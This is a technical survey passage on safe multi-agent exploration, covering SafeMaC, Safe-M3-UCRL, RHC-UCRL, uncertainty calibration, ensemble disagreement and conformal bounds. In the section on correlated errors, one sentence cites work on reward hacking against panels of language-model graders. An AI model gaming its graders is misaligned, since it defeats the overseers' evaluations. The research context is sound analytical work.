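Suppose a drone wants to reach a cell eight steps away along a corridor. It flies to the third cell and measures there. If the new lower bound is 0.2, the drone can go two cells further. If the lower bound at the fifth cell is 0.3, the drone can safely reach its goal at the eighth. But if the upper bound at the third cell drops to 0.05, measuring there again cannot certify even the next cell, and the drone needs another route.

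#### Measuring only where it matters

SafeMaC does not certify every cell it can. It repeats these steps:

1. It places the drones one after another in the parts of the grid that may be safe. Each drone gets the position that would add the most coverage if the density were as high as plausible.
2. If the density around these positions is still uncertain, each drone's goal is the cell in its own area with the most uncertain density. Otherwise, its goal is the cell there whose safety is most uncertain.
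3. If all the goals are certified as safe, the drones fly there and measure the density.
4. If a goal is not certified, the drone measures safety at a certified cell that could help to extend the safe set toward the goal.
5. The method updates its bounds. If this changes which areas may be reachable, it chooses new positions.

The algorithm stops once it has estimated the density around the chosen positions accurately enough and determined whether the cells there are safe. If dangerous weather separates the drones, each group covers its own region.

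The first step chooses positions greedily because finding the best joint arrangement is computationally hard. For this kind of score, a greedy choice reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the drones visit only safe cells and eventually get within a small error of that 63%. The bound on the number of safety measurements grows with the number of reachable cells, and halving ε at least quadruples that bound.

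The experiments compared SafeMaC with two other methods, using three agents on a 30 × 30 grid. The environments were randomly generated landscapes, maps with obstacles, and data from a gorilla sanctuary, where cloud cover stood in for dangerous weather. Each type had 50 versions. PassiveMaC stays in the pessimistic set and learns about safety only from measurements it happens to make while covering the area. It finished quickly but reached much lower coverage. Two-Stage explores the whole reachable safe region first and then looks for the best positions. It reached about the same coverage as SafeMaC, but SafeMaC was up to 50% more sample-efficient. If the best positions are hard to identify, though, SafeMaC may also have to explore the whole region.

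The drones can also stop early. SafeMaC always keeps a set of safe positions for them to take up, which it chooses by counting only certified cells and assuming the lowest plausible density.

Working together helps the drones because a measurement by one can certify cells for the others, and the greedy step keeps them from all watching the same nests. But the safety value depends only on each drone's own location, so two drones could collide in the same certified cell without breaking the constraint. They would need a separate rule to keep them apart.

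SafeMaC also chooses targets without planning informative routes between them. Later single-agent work by Prajapat and others, described in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, uses model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead and replans as the agent moves. This method does not have to compute the safe set explicitly, and it ensures that the agent can always return to a safe state.

### Safe-M3-UCRL: a safety margin for a whole fleet

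The population constraint of Jusup and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, requires h(μₜ) ≥ 0 for the distribution of agents μₜ at every step. Their method for enforcing it, Safe-M3-UCRL, assumes there are enough identical agents to treat them as a continuous distribution. It learns how a representative agent's movement depends on its state, its action and the distribution of the others.

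The planner can only predict this distribution. If a ride-hailing company expects its cars to be well spread out but misjudges the traffic, the real distribution could break the constraint even though the predicted one satisfies it. The method therefore leaves a margin for this error.

Let μ̃ₜ be the predicted distribution, and suppose the real one is at most a distance Dₜ away. This distance is the average distance that agents would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose also that h changes by at most L_h per unit of distance. Then

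if h(μ̃ₜ) ≥ L_h Dₜ, then h(μₜ) ≥ 0

For example, if L_h is 2 and the cars may end up 0.05 away from where the planner expects them, the predicted distribution needs a margin of at least 0.1. The reasoning is the same as in SafeMaC, which subtracts the largest possible change in q over a distance. Here the distance is between two distributions and comes from the model's uncertainty.

In each episode, the method does the following:

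1. It fits a model to the data so far. In the experiments, the model is an ensemble of ten neural networks.
2. It computes the margin for each step.
3. It searches for a policy and a plausible model that together maximise

   E{ Σₜ [ r + λ log( h(μ̃ₜ₊₁) − L_h Dₜ₊₁ ) ] }

4. It carries out the policy, records where the representative agent goes, and adds this to the data.

The logarithm acts as a barrier because it falls without limit as the constraint's slack, measured after subtracting the margin, approaches zero. It is 0 when the slack is 1, −2.3 when it is 0.1 and −6.9 when it is 0.001. The search uses hallucinated control to find a favourable model, which also makes the predicted value of h optimistic, so safety comes entirely from the margin, which is wide enough to cover any plausible model. As the uncertainty shrinks, the margin narrows and the planner can use distributions closer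 to the limit.

#### How large the margin has to be

Jusup and colleagues derive a value for Dₜ that is large enough if the model is calibrated:

Dₜ = 2 β t Kᵗ⁻¹ σ_max, with K = 1 + 2(1 + L_π)(L_f + 2β L_σ)

where σ_max is the model's largest uncertainty anywhere and β sets the width of its error bounds. L_f, L_π and L_σ limit how quickly the dynamics, the policy and the uncertainty can change from one situation to a similar one. The margin grows with time because an error in the first step puts the agents in the wrong place for the second, and so on.

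This growth makes the formula extremely conservative. Even in a mild case, with L_f = 1, L_π = L_σ = 0 and β = 1, K is 3, and Dₜ at the twelfth step is about 4.3 million times σ_max. The vehicle experiment described below has twelve steps, uses L_h = 0.1, and measures distance in units of the side of a square city map. Even a perfectly even spread of vehicles exceeds the required value by only 0.97, so in this mild case it would satisfy the tightened constraint at the last step only if σ_max were below about two millionths of the map's side. A usable margin has to be far narrower than the one in the proof. Jusup and colleagues set β and L_h by hand, so their experiments show the approach's practical performance more than they confirm its guarantee.

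#### A swarm and a taxi fleet

In the first test, a swarm moves around a ring where some positions give more reward than others. The constraint keeps the agents spread out by requiring their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are distributed, to be at least 95% of its maximum. Learning was erratic at first, but after about 50 episodes all ten runs approached the result of a planner that knew the true dynamics. The learned policy kept the swarm within the limit for a whole episode, but methods that only penalised crowding did not.

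The second test simulated a ride-hailing fleet during the evening peak in Shenzhen, using vehicle data from 2016. Each episode was one day, and the planner moved idle vehicles every 15 minutes. It was rewarded for matching the distribution of vehicles to passenger demand, but the entropy of that distribution had to be at least 85% of the maximum. Following demand alone would have given 67%. After about 80 days, the method performed as well as the planner that knew the dynamics, though its performance was volatile for the first 60. With data from ten vehicles a day instead of one, learning took about 15 days.

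The learned policy met the constraint by a wide margin. The entropy was about 96% of the maximum in the model with infinitely many vehicles and about 92% when the planner controlled 10,000. The fleet was spread out more than the constraint required, which left fewer vehicles where demand was highest. These results are for trained policies, so they don't show whether the fleet met the constraint on each of the volatile early days.

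The simulated planner also sent some vehicles into water. The constraint applies only to the overall distribution of vehicles, so a vehicle in a lake still counts toward an even spread. Jusup and colleagues suggest giving such places zero weight in the constraint.

### RHC-UCRL: planning against an adversary

So far, the worst case has concerned facts the agents don't know, such as the weather or the traffic. Another agent can also make things worse by what it chooses to do. Ganguly and colleagues therefore model everything outside the agent's control as an adversary. The next state depends on the state, the agent's action a and the adversary's action ā:

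sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, āₜ) + noise

The agent has to learn f. It looks for the policy π with the best worst-case reward, on the condition that its worst-case safety score stays at or above a threshold b:

max_π min_π̄ J(π, π̄), subject to min_π̄ U(π, π̄) ≥ b

where π̄ is the adversary's policy, J the expected reward and U the expected safety score. Higher values of U are safer.

#### Why one adversary cannot serve both aims

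The two minimums may call for different adversaries. Suppose a car merges into a busy lane, and the driver beside it can respond in two ways:

| Driver's response | Car's reward | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Block the car | 2 | 10 |
| Cut in sharply | 8 | 4 |

The worst-case reward is 2 and the worst-case safety score is 4, but they come from different responses by the driver. If the safety score must be at least 6, the car should not merge like this, because the driver might cut in.

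A Lagrangian method combines the two aims by having one adversary minimise J + λU. With λ = 0.5, blocking gives 7 and cutting in gives 10, so the adversary blocks. The safety score is then 10, which does not reveal the danger. With λ = 2, blocking gives 22 and cutting in gives 16, so the adversary cuts in. This reveals the danger, but the reward is then 8 instead of the worst-case 2. No value of λ gives both worst cases, because they come from different responses.

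Ganguly and colleagues use a rectified penalty instead, which applies only when the safety score is too low:

max_π min_π̄ { J(π, π̄) − λ max( 0, b − U(π, π̄) ) }

With λ = 30, blocking still gives 2, because the safety score is high enough to avoid a penalty. Cutting in gives 8 − 30 × 2 = −52, so the adversary cuts in and merging scores very poorly. If the car chooses a policy that stays safe whatever the driver does, the penalty is always zero, and the adversary can only reduce the reward. With a large λ, the adversary therefore focuses on lowering the reward only when it cannot make the car unsafe.

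The penalty must be large enough for the task. Suppose λ is 30 and a policy can earn at most 500, as in one of the experiments below. A policy that earns the full 500 but misses the safety requirement by 16 still scores 500 − 30 × 16 = 20, which is higher than the score of a safe policy that earns nothing.

#### The algorithm and what it promises

The method, RHC-UCRL, first fits a model with error bounds, as the other methods do. It then repeats three steps:

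1. It chooses the agent's policy by maximising the penalised score against the worst adversary. Both the reward and the safety score take their most optimistic plausible values.
2. It chooses the adversary's policy by minimising the penalised score against this agent, with the most pessimistic plausible values for both.
3. It runs the two policies against each other and adds the results to the data.

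The first step of RHC-UCRL is optimistic about the constraint, which departs from the principle at the start of this section. Suppose the model puts the worst-case safety score of a merge between 4 and 9, and the requirement is at least 6. A pessimistic method would forbid the merge until it had better data. RHC-UCRL uses the upper value, 9, so it applies no penalty and may try the merge. If the true value is 4, the agent breaks the constraint and learns from the result. Safe-M3-UCRL also searches with an optimistic model, but unlike RHC-UCRL, it then subtracts a margin large enough to cover the error.

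Its guarantee therefore says that violations become rare on average, not that they never happen. For T episodes of H steps, Ganguly and colleagues bound both the regret and the total violation by expressions that contain

βᴴ Cᴴ H^(3/2) √(T Γ)

where β again sets the width of the error bounds, Γ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn, and C depends on how quickly the dynamics, the policies and the uncertainty can change. The bound covers total violation, not net violation, but it concerns only the adversary that the algorithm actually played, which need not be the one that would do the most damage in reality.

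The bounds also depend on the penalty, which the theory sets to λ = T^κ, with κ between 0 and 1/2. A larger penalty prevents more violations but increases the effect of errors in the safety estimate. If we ignore β and Γ, regret grows as T^(1/2 + κ), while violation has a term that grows as T^(1 − κ). If κ is 1/4, both grow as T^(3/4), and halving the average violation per episode takes 16 times as many episodes. The factor Cᴴ is a bigger problem because it exceeds 10¹⁵⁰ with C = 2 and 500 steps, so the theorem cannot predict how many violations to expect in practice.

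#### Two tests with disturbances

Ganguly and colleagues compared RHC-UCRL with RH-UCRL, an earlier version without constraints. In the first test, the agent balanced a pole on a cart while the adversary disturbed their speeds. The constraint limited the cart's total distance from the centre to 30. RHC-UCRL nearly reached the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and stayed within the limit. RH-UCRL earned slightly less and persistently exceeded the limit after about 1,000 episodes.

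In the second test, the agent kept a pendulum upright, with a cost whenever it dropped too low. RHC-UCRL again stayed within the limit, but RH-UCRL earned more reward by ignoring the limit. The constraint reduced reward in this test but not in the first.

These results show that the penalty works in simple tasks, but not whether it works better than other ways of enforcing a constraint, because the only baseline had no constraint. The adversary only disturbed a machine, and neither test included another agent with its own aims, such as the driver in the merging example.

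### Which assumptions survive in a real deployment

The three multi-agent guarantees rest on different conditions:

| | SafeMaC | Safe-M3-UCRL | RHC-UCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe starting point | A safe cell for every agent | A safe distribution at the start of every episode | Not required |
| Smoothness | A known limit on how fast the hazard changes | Limits for the dynamics, policies, reward, constraint and uncertainty | Limits for the dynamics, policies, reward, safety score and uncertainty |
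| Known in advance | How the agents move | The reward and the constraint | The reward and the safety score |
| Calibration | Error bounds hold everywhere at once | Same | Same |
| Control | One planner directs all agents | All agents follow one policy | One planner controls the agent and, during learning, the adversary |
| Promise, with high probability | Every visited cell is safe | The population constraint always holds | Average violation shrinks toward zero |

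A safe starting point is often realistic. Drones can start from a hangar, and robots can start with a slow policy that engineers have already tested. A safe start is harder to arrange for a fleet of passenger vehicles. In the Shenzhen simulation, every evening began with the vehicles spread evenly over the map, but real vehicles start wherever their last passengers got out. If that distribution already breaks the constraint, the method has no safe starting point.

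Smoothness depends on what the agents can measure. If a robot's only sensor detects collisions with walls, the reading changes abruptly and gives no warning. In SafeMaC's obstacle maps, each agent measured its distance to the nearest obstacle, which changes gradually. The planner also needs a correct limit on the rate of change. In the earlier certification example, if q could fall by 0.15 per cell instead of 0.1, SafeMaC would still certify the cell three steps away, even though its value might be −0.15. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not apply if the hazard is less regular than they assume.

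Designers can usually specify the reward and the constraint because they decide what the system is for. An incomplete constraint is a more likely problem, as with the vehicles in the water. Calibration is harder to ensure, especially for Safe-M3-UCRL and RHC-UCRL, because their experiments used neural network ensembles, which do not guarantee it.

Central control is realistic for a company that runs its own fleet, but not for traffic that includes other people's cars. RHC-UCRL appears to suit mixed traffic best because it plans for uncooperative drivers, but during learning it also chooses the adversary's actions. Nobody can order real drivers to try the most dangerous response, and doing so would be reckless, so a designer would have to run this part in a simulator and then deal with the differences between simulated and real drivers.

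Other learning agents cause a further problem for SafeMaC. Its lower bounds can rise with new data but never fall, so a certified cell stays certified. This is correct if the hazard is fixed. But if a storm moves in, or other robots that create the hazard change their routes, the old certificate is wrong and SafeMaC cannot withdraw it. A designer could let certificates expire, but the agents would then have to keep measuring and could be stranded if the certificates along their way back expired before they returned.

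RHC-UCRL handles changing behaviour better because its model takes the other agent's action as an input, so its data stay valid when that agent's policy changes. In practice, the agent must be able to observe the other agent's actions and must plan for every action the other might take. For example, a car that plans only for other drivers braking or blocking has no protection if one reverses.

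## How far the uncertainty estimates can be trusted

The safety guarantees in the previous section hold only if the model's error bounds contain the true values. Suppose a car may cross a junction only if the worst plausible crash rate is at most 1%. If its bounds are wrong and the true rate is 10%, the car can follow this rule and still crash in one crossing out of ten. Ganguly and colleagues' method needs the bounds to hold for all states, actions and episodes at once. They add that without this assumption, a model's epistemic uncertainty also "does not provably guide exploration".

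### What calibration means and how to test it

A forecast is calibrated if events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. 95% error bounds should contain the true value 95% of the time. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov et al., 2019) points out that calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If one crossing in 100 ends in a crash, a model that predicts a 1% risk for every crossing is calibrated, but it does not help a car choose which junctions to avoid. Useful forecasts are also sharp, which means that their probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

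The most direct test is coverage, or how often outcomes fall within the stated bounds when the model is tested on data it did not train on. For probabilities, the usual summary is the expected calibration error. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes sorting predictions into bins by stated confidence and measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. The error is the average gap, with more weight on fuller bins.

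Average coverage can hide failures where they matter most. If 95% bounds hold at all 950 steps on the open road and fail at all 50 steps inside junctions, their average coverage is still exactly 95%.

Testers also measure the correlation between uncertainty and actual error, and check whether uncertainty is higher for unfamiliar inputs. The usual score for the second check, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. Dividing every uncertainty by 100 would change neither the correlation nor the AUROC, but it would make the resulting bounds far too narrow.

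Published calibration tests with several agents are rare. *ICMAPE* (2026), which studies agents that explore together purely to gain information, reports an expected calibration error of 0.0065 over 10,000 trajectories, with a gap of at most 0.02 between stated confidence and observed frequency in each of ten bins. This is very good, but 52% of the predictions had a stated confidence below 10%, and these easy cases dominate the average. The test also concerned the probabilities of possible answers, whereas safe exploration needs bounds on costs or the next state.

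### "Low disagreement, therefore safe"

A car approaches a junction it has never seen, and all five of its critics predict a crash cost near zero. The argument for entering runs as follows:

1. Separately trained critics disagree where they lack data.
2. These critics agree about this junction.
3. They must therefore have enough data to predict its cost.
4. They predict a low cost, so it is safe to enter.

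The first premise is unreliable. Critics can agree because they have learned the truth, but also because they have all made the same mistake.

#### Data without crashes

If every crossing in the training data went well, each critic has seen only zero costs. Predicting zero everywhere fits these data perfectly, and all five critics may learn to do so. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes the same problem with rewards, where an ensemble that has never received a reward may predict zero for all states. Resampling the data does not help, as the earlier example of ten failed lifts showed. Ghasemipour and colleagues had a related problem in offline learning. When the data came only from experts, their ensemble had no examples of bad actions, and they sometimes had to add a separate penalty on actions outside the data.

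A calibration test can miss this failure too. If the test data contain no crashes, a predicted crash rate of zero is perfectly calibrated. But a car that crashes on 1% of crossings would still complete 300 crossings without a crash about 5% of the time, so 300 safe crossings do not rule out that rate, and they are even weaker evidence about a different junction.

Two cars may each have crossed a junction hundreds of times, but never at the same moment. A critic that receives only one car's observations and action may assign low uncertainty to their first simultaneous crossing.

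#### Errors that all members share

Suppose each of k estimators has an error with mean 0 and variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles* (2020) gives the expected squared error of their average:

(1 + ρ(k − 1)) σ² / k

Under the same assumptions, the expected variance among the estimators is

(1 − ρ)(k − 1) σ² / k

These two quantities always add up to σ². As the errors become more correlated, the disagreement shrinks by exactly as much as the squared error of the average grows. With five estimators and σ = 1, the square roots of the two quantities are:

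| Correlation of errors | Typical disagreement | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The disagreement is twice the actual error if the errors are independent, but less than half the actual error if their correlation is 0.8. A designer who sees only the disagreement cannot tell which case applies.

Critics with the same architecture, data and training targets are likely to share some errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes this problem in panels of language models that grade answers. If a misleading feature shifts every grader's score in the same way, the average changes but the scores still agree. The problem can also extend across agents in a team. All agents in the EMAX experiments shared one ensemble, so a second agent's estimate would not have been an independent check on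 the first agent's.

#### Other agents' new policies

Even a model calibrated last week can be wrong if other drivers have since changed their policies. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that the possible loss of coverage grows with the distance between the old and new distributions of errors. If a model's 95% bounds always fail in a new traffic pattern, coverage falls to 85.5% when that pattern accounts for a tenth of encounters and to 47.5% when it accounts for half. The critics may still agree, because they were all trained on the old traffic.

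### Ten separate bounds are weaker than one

Suppose ten cars approach a junction, and a planner has a separate 95% bound on each car's position. The plan is safe only if all ten bounds hold. Each bound fails 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 10 × 5% = 50%. This calculation, called the union bound, guarantees only 50% joint coverage. If the failures are independent, the joint coverage is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

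| How the failures occur | All ten bounds hold | Average number that fail, when any do |
|---|---|---|
| Never two at once | 50% | 1 |
| Independently | 60% | 1.2 |
| Always together | 95% | 10 |

Correlated failures therefore raise the joint coverage but make each failure more serious. In the last row, when a failure occurs, the planner is wrong about every car at once.

To guarantee 95% joint coverage however the errors are correlated, each of the ten bounds has to hold 99.5% of the time. If the errors are normally distributed, the bounds have to widen from 1.96 to 2.81 standard deviations, or by 43%. Over 100 time steps there are 1,000 bounds, so each has to hold 99.995% of the time, which requires 4.06 standard deviations. That is only about twice the original width, but it relies on the normal distribution being accurate for errors that occur once in 20,000 predictions, and few datasets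 are large enough to check that.

### Single-agent evidence on which signals work

The experiments in this part all involve one agent. They show how uncertainty estimates fail even without other learners, but researchers have not repeated them with several agents.

#### Q-values or next states

In *Query the Agent*, Alverio, Katz and Barbu (2022) trained an agent to navigate mazes by setting it goals where its uncertainty was high. Each of the agent's three critics had a small extra layer that predicted the agent's next state from the same internal features used to compute the Q-value. The standard deviation of the three predictions served as the uncertainty estimate. When they used disagreement among the Q-values instead, the agent learned far more slowly on average over 12 runs.

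The paper explains that a Q-value estimate has three sources of noise (the reward, the next state and the estimated value of that state), while a next-state prediction has only one. But the critics also learned their Q-values from a shared target, which tends to remove disagreement, as the earlier comparison of averaged and separate targets showed. The experiment therefore does not show how well Q-value disagreement would have worked if each critic had learned from its own target.

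Performance also collapsed when Alverio and colleagues added a little random noise to the uncertainty estimates. They see this as evidence that the method needs very precise estimates. The rule for choosing goals may be partly responsible. It scales the uncertainties to between 0 and 1 and, with the published settings, selects only goals that score at least 0.94, so small errors can change which goals are eligible.

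The advantage of next-state predictions may shrink when there are other agents. In a maze, a move has a predictable result, but a car's next observation also depends on what other drivers do. The critics' agreement about the next state also doesn't guarantee safety, because they could predict two cars' positions correctly and still underestimate how harmful a collision would be.

#### Comparing a model with its own values

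Filos and colleagues measure the inconsistency between an agent's stored value and the values it computes by simulating different numbers of steps. They tested whether this inconsistency can be used to detect unfamiliar situations. When they withheld all data about one corner of a 5 × 5 grid, the inconsistency was higher there than in the states the agent had visited. In five video games, it was higher on unseen levels than on training levels, and it fell as the agent trained on more levels.

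This method needs only one model and one value function, but it is vulnerable to false agreement. If the model wrongly predicts no crashes and the stored crash cost is also zero, the result is zero however many steps are simulated. False agreement is more likely with some agents, such as Dreamer, which was included in the study. Dreamer learns its values entirely from experience simulated by its model, so the values become consistent with the model even where the model is wrong.

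#### Detecting the unfamiliar or predicting the error

Diaz-Bone and colleagues, who developed DEVOTE, examined how deep networks represent uncertainty, propagate it to earlier decisions and use it to explore. To test representation, they sorted each of eight standard prediction datasets by one input variable and withheld the middle third from training. They used AUROC to measure how well the uncertainty estimates separated familiar points from withheld points with unusually large prediction errors. Two of the methods added a fixed random function to each ensemble member, either an ordinary random network or a function built from random cosine waves, whose smoothness is easier to control.

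| Method | AUROC | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten networks on resampled data | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Random-network prior | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Cosine prior, length scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |
| Cosine prior, length scale 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |

The cosine priors were clearly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the ordinary ensemble's uncertainty tracked the size of the error more closely. Even so, its correlation with error size was only 0.304, so it explained about 9% of the variation. An exploring agent may only need to know that an input is unfamiliar, but a safety limit depends on how wrong the prediction could be.

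Propagating uncertainty with DEVOTE had a similar limitation. In the pole-swinging test described earlier, it gave better uncertainty estimates than ordinary training, but its value estimates were still poor in some rarely visited states. The DEVOTE paper does not treat the uncertainty ranges as calibrated confidence intervals.

How well DEVOTE's agents explored using the uncertainty signal also depended on the strength of the partial resets that keep their networks adaptable. Inactive neurons are a sign that a network can no longer adapt, but a moderate reset could eliminate almost all of them and still leave the agent exploring too little. An agent with few inactive neurons may therefore still be following its uncertainty signal poorly.

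#### The price of diversity

Training more varied critics should make false agreement less likely, but it can make individual ensemble members perform worse. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of ten members that took turns acting and shared their data. Individual members did worse than an agent trained alone in most of 55 Atari games and in three of four movement tasks. Taking a vote or average over the members often made up for the loss, which may explain why earlier studies overlooked it.

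Each ensemble member generated only a tenth of its training data. To test whether this caused the members' poor performance, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on identical batches, with one agent generating 90% of the data and the other 10%. The second agent did much worse, by about as much as the ensemble members had. Using fewer members or sharing more layers improved the individual members but reduced the benefit of voting. Training each member to also predict the others' values reduced the problem and kept the ensemble's advantages.

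This effect may be larger or smaller in EMAX, which chooses actions using the mean and spread of the whole ensemble. In a team, mismatch would come both from other members' data and from old data that reflect teammates' earlier policies.

Larger ensembles also take more computation. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' offline experiments, increasing the ensemble from four to 64 networks raised the score from 47 to 73 on one large maze and from 58 to 71 on another, but made training almost six times slower. On data with little variety, the larger ensemble made no noticeable difference to the scores.

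### Remedies and their limits

#### Priors that survive the data

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer address the problem of crash-free data with the fixed random function that DEVOTE also builds on. Each ensemble member has a different random function, so the members can still disagree at an unseen junction even if every recorded cost was zero.

The quality of the uncertainty estimates depends heavily on the choice of random function, which acts as a prior. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that common random-network priors were almost straight lines over the range they tested, so fitting them at a few points also cancelled them between those points. For DEVOTE, they chose the length scale for each task by trying several values and comparing how well the agent explored. A designer cannot safely choose a prior this way when exploration can cause real crashes. The prior's scale also matters. If the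 random functions vary by 0.01 and the penalty for a crash is 100, the estimates may show that a junction is unfamiliar but greatly understate the danger.

Dropout, a substitute for an ensemble that needs less computation, has a more basic flaw. It switches off random parts of one network and measures how much the predictions vary. Osband and colleagues prove that duplicating the whole dataset leaves this variation unchanged, so it does not distinguish one observation from a thousand identical ones. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) nevertheless uses five dropout passes to estimate critics' uncertainty, but only to create rewards during training, where a rough signal may be enough. These estimates would be a poor basis for a safety bound.

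#### Recalibration

Malik and colleagues correct a model's probabilities after training. They set aside some data and check how often outcomes fall below each predicted percentile. If 70% of outcomes fall below the model's 90th percentile and 90% fall below its 99th, the recalibrated model uses the old 99th percentile as its new 90th.

One test of recalibration involved ordering perishable goods, using sales data for 100 products from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. Recalibration cut shortages from 5.4% to 2.8% of the units shipped, while waste rose from 1.0% to 2.2%. The total number of units wasted or missing fell from 20,506 to 16,793. In a separate test of the UCB rule, recalibration made no significant difference when the model's assumptions were correct. On census data, where the assumptions did not hold, it raised the average reward from 208 to 604 out of a possible 1,200.

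Recalibration can correct systematic overconfidence, but only for situations like those in the held-out data. If those data contained no crashes, it would leave a prediction of zero crashes unchanged. Malik and colleagues also note that it is difficult to correct many related quantities together, as a joint prediction for ten cars requires.

#### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction calculates a bound directly from past errors. A car records its largest error in predicting another car's position in each of K encounters. For a failure probability ε, it sorts these errors and uses the one at position

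⌈(K + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

With 99 encounters and ε = 0.05, the car sets its margin to the 95th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 metres, the car adds 1.8 metres around its predictions. The error in the next encounter will then be within the margin with a probability of at least 95%, averaged over possible sets of 99 encounters. This holds even if the prediction model is poor, and for any distribution of errors. However, the old and new encounters must be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability.

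Taking the largest error over all cars and time steps in each encounter gives a bound that holds for all of them jointly, without a union bound. But the bound requires new encounters to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, and this fails when other agents respond to the new margin. For example, if a car leaves more space, other drivers may cut in, which would make their behaviour differ from that in the recorded encounters.

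Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, address this by recalibrating repeatedly:

1. The car drives with its current margin and records new encounters.
2. It computes a new margin from those encounters alone.
3. It drives with the new margin and repeats the process until the margin stops changing.

The process converges if other agents do not react too strongly to changes in the margin. For example, if a one-metre change alters the encounters enough to move the next margin by at most half a metre, the distance from the stable margin at least halves in every round. If a one-metre change could move the next margin by more than one metre, the margin might never settle. In simulations with two and three agents, success rates were up to 9.6% better than with other conformal methods. The other agents reacted to the car but did not learn, so the tests did not include partners whose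 policies keep changing.

Convergence also does not make the earlier rounds safe. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an iterative method of this kind does not guarantee coverage after each policy update. The paper instead widens the bounds to allow for how much an update could change the errors, which requires a valid limit on that change. Another approach adjusts the bounds continually, but it guarantees coverage only on average over the long run, so failures could still cluster just after a partner changes its policy.

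#### Discarding old data

Using only recent encounters helps when other drivers change their policies, but it limits the coverage a conformal bound can guarantee. The bound needs at least 19 encounters for 95% coverage, 199 for 99.5% and 19,999 for 99.995%. With fewer, its margin is infinite. If other drivers change their policies every 100 encounters, the car can never collect enough relevant data for a finite 99.5% bound.

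A designer can also watch for changes by checking how often recent outcomes fall outside the bounds. If the 95% bounds are valid, the chance that four or more outcomes in 20 independent encounters fall outside them is only about 2%, so that many would be a reason to slow down and recalibrate. This check can detect a change only after several predictions have failed.

#### A check that does not use the estimate

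Any uncertainty estimate can fail without warning, so a safety-critical system also needs protection that does not depend on such estimates. For example, a shield or an emergency brake can act on measured distances even when all the critics predict no danger.

A safety check that backs up the uncertainty estimate must have different weaknesses from it. Suppose the critics that produce the estimate miss 5% of dangerous situations, and an automatic brake also misses 5%. If their failures are independent, both will miss only 0.25% of these situations, but if they rely on the same camera, they could miss the same 5%. The brake also needs correct assumptions about stopping distances, and its response must be safe in traffic.

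Designers can test the complete system by counting crashes. To show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below one in 10,000 crossings, they need about 30,000 crash-free crossings under conditions that match real use. If the cars or the drivers around them later learn new policies, those crossings no longer provide the same assurance.
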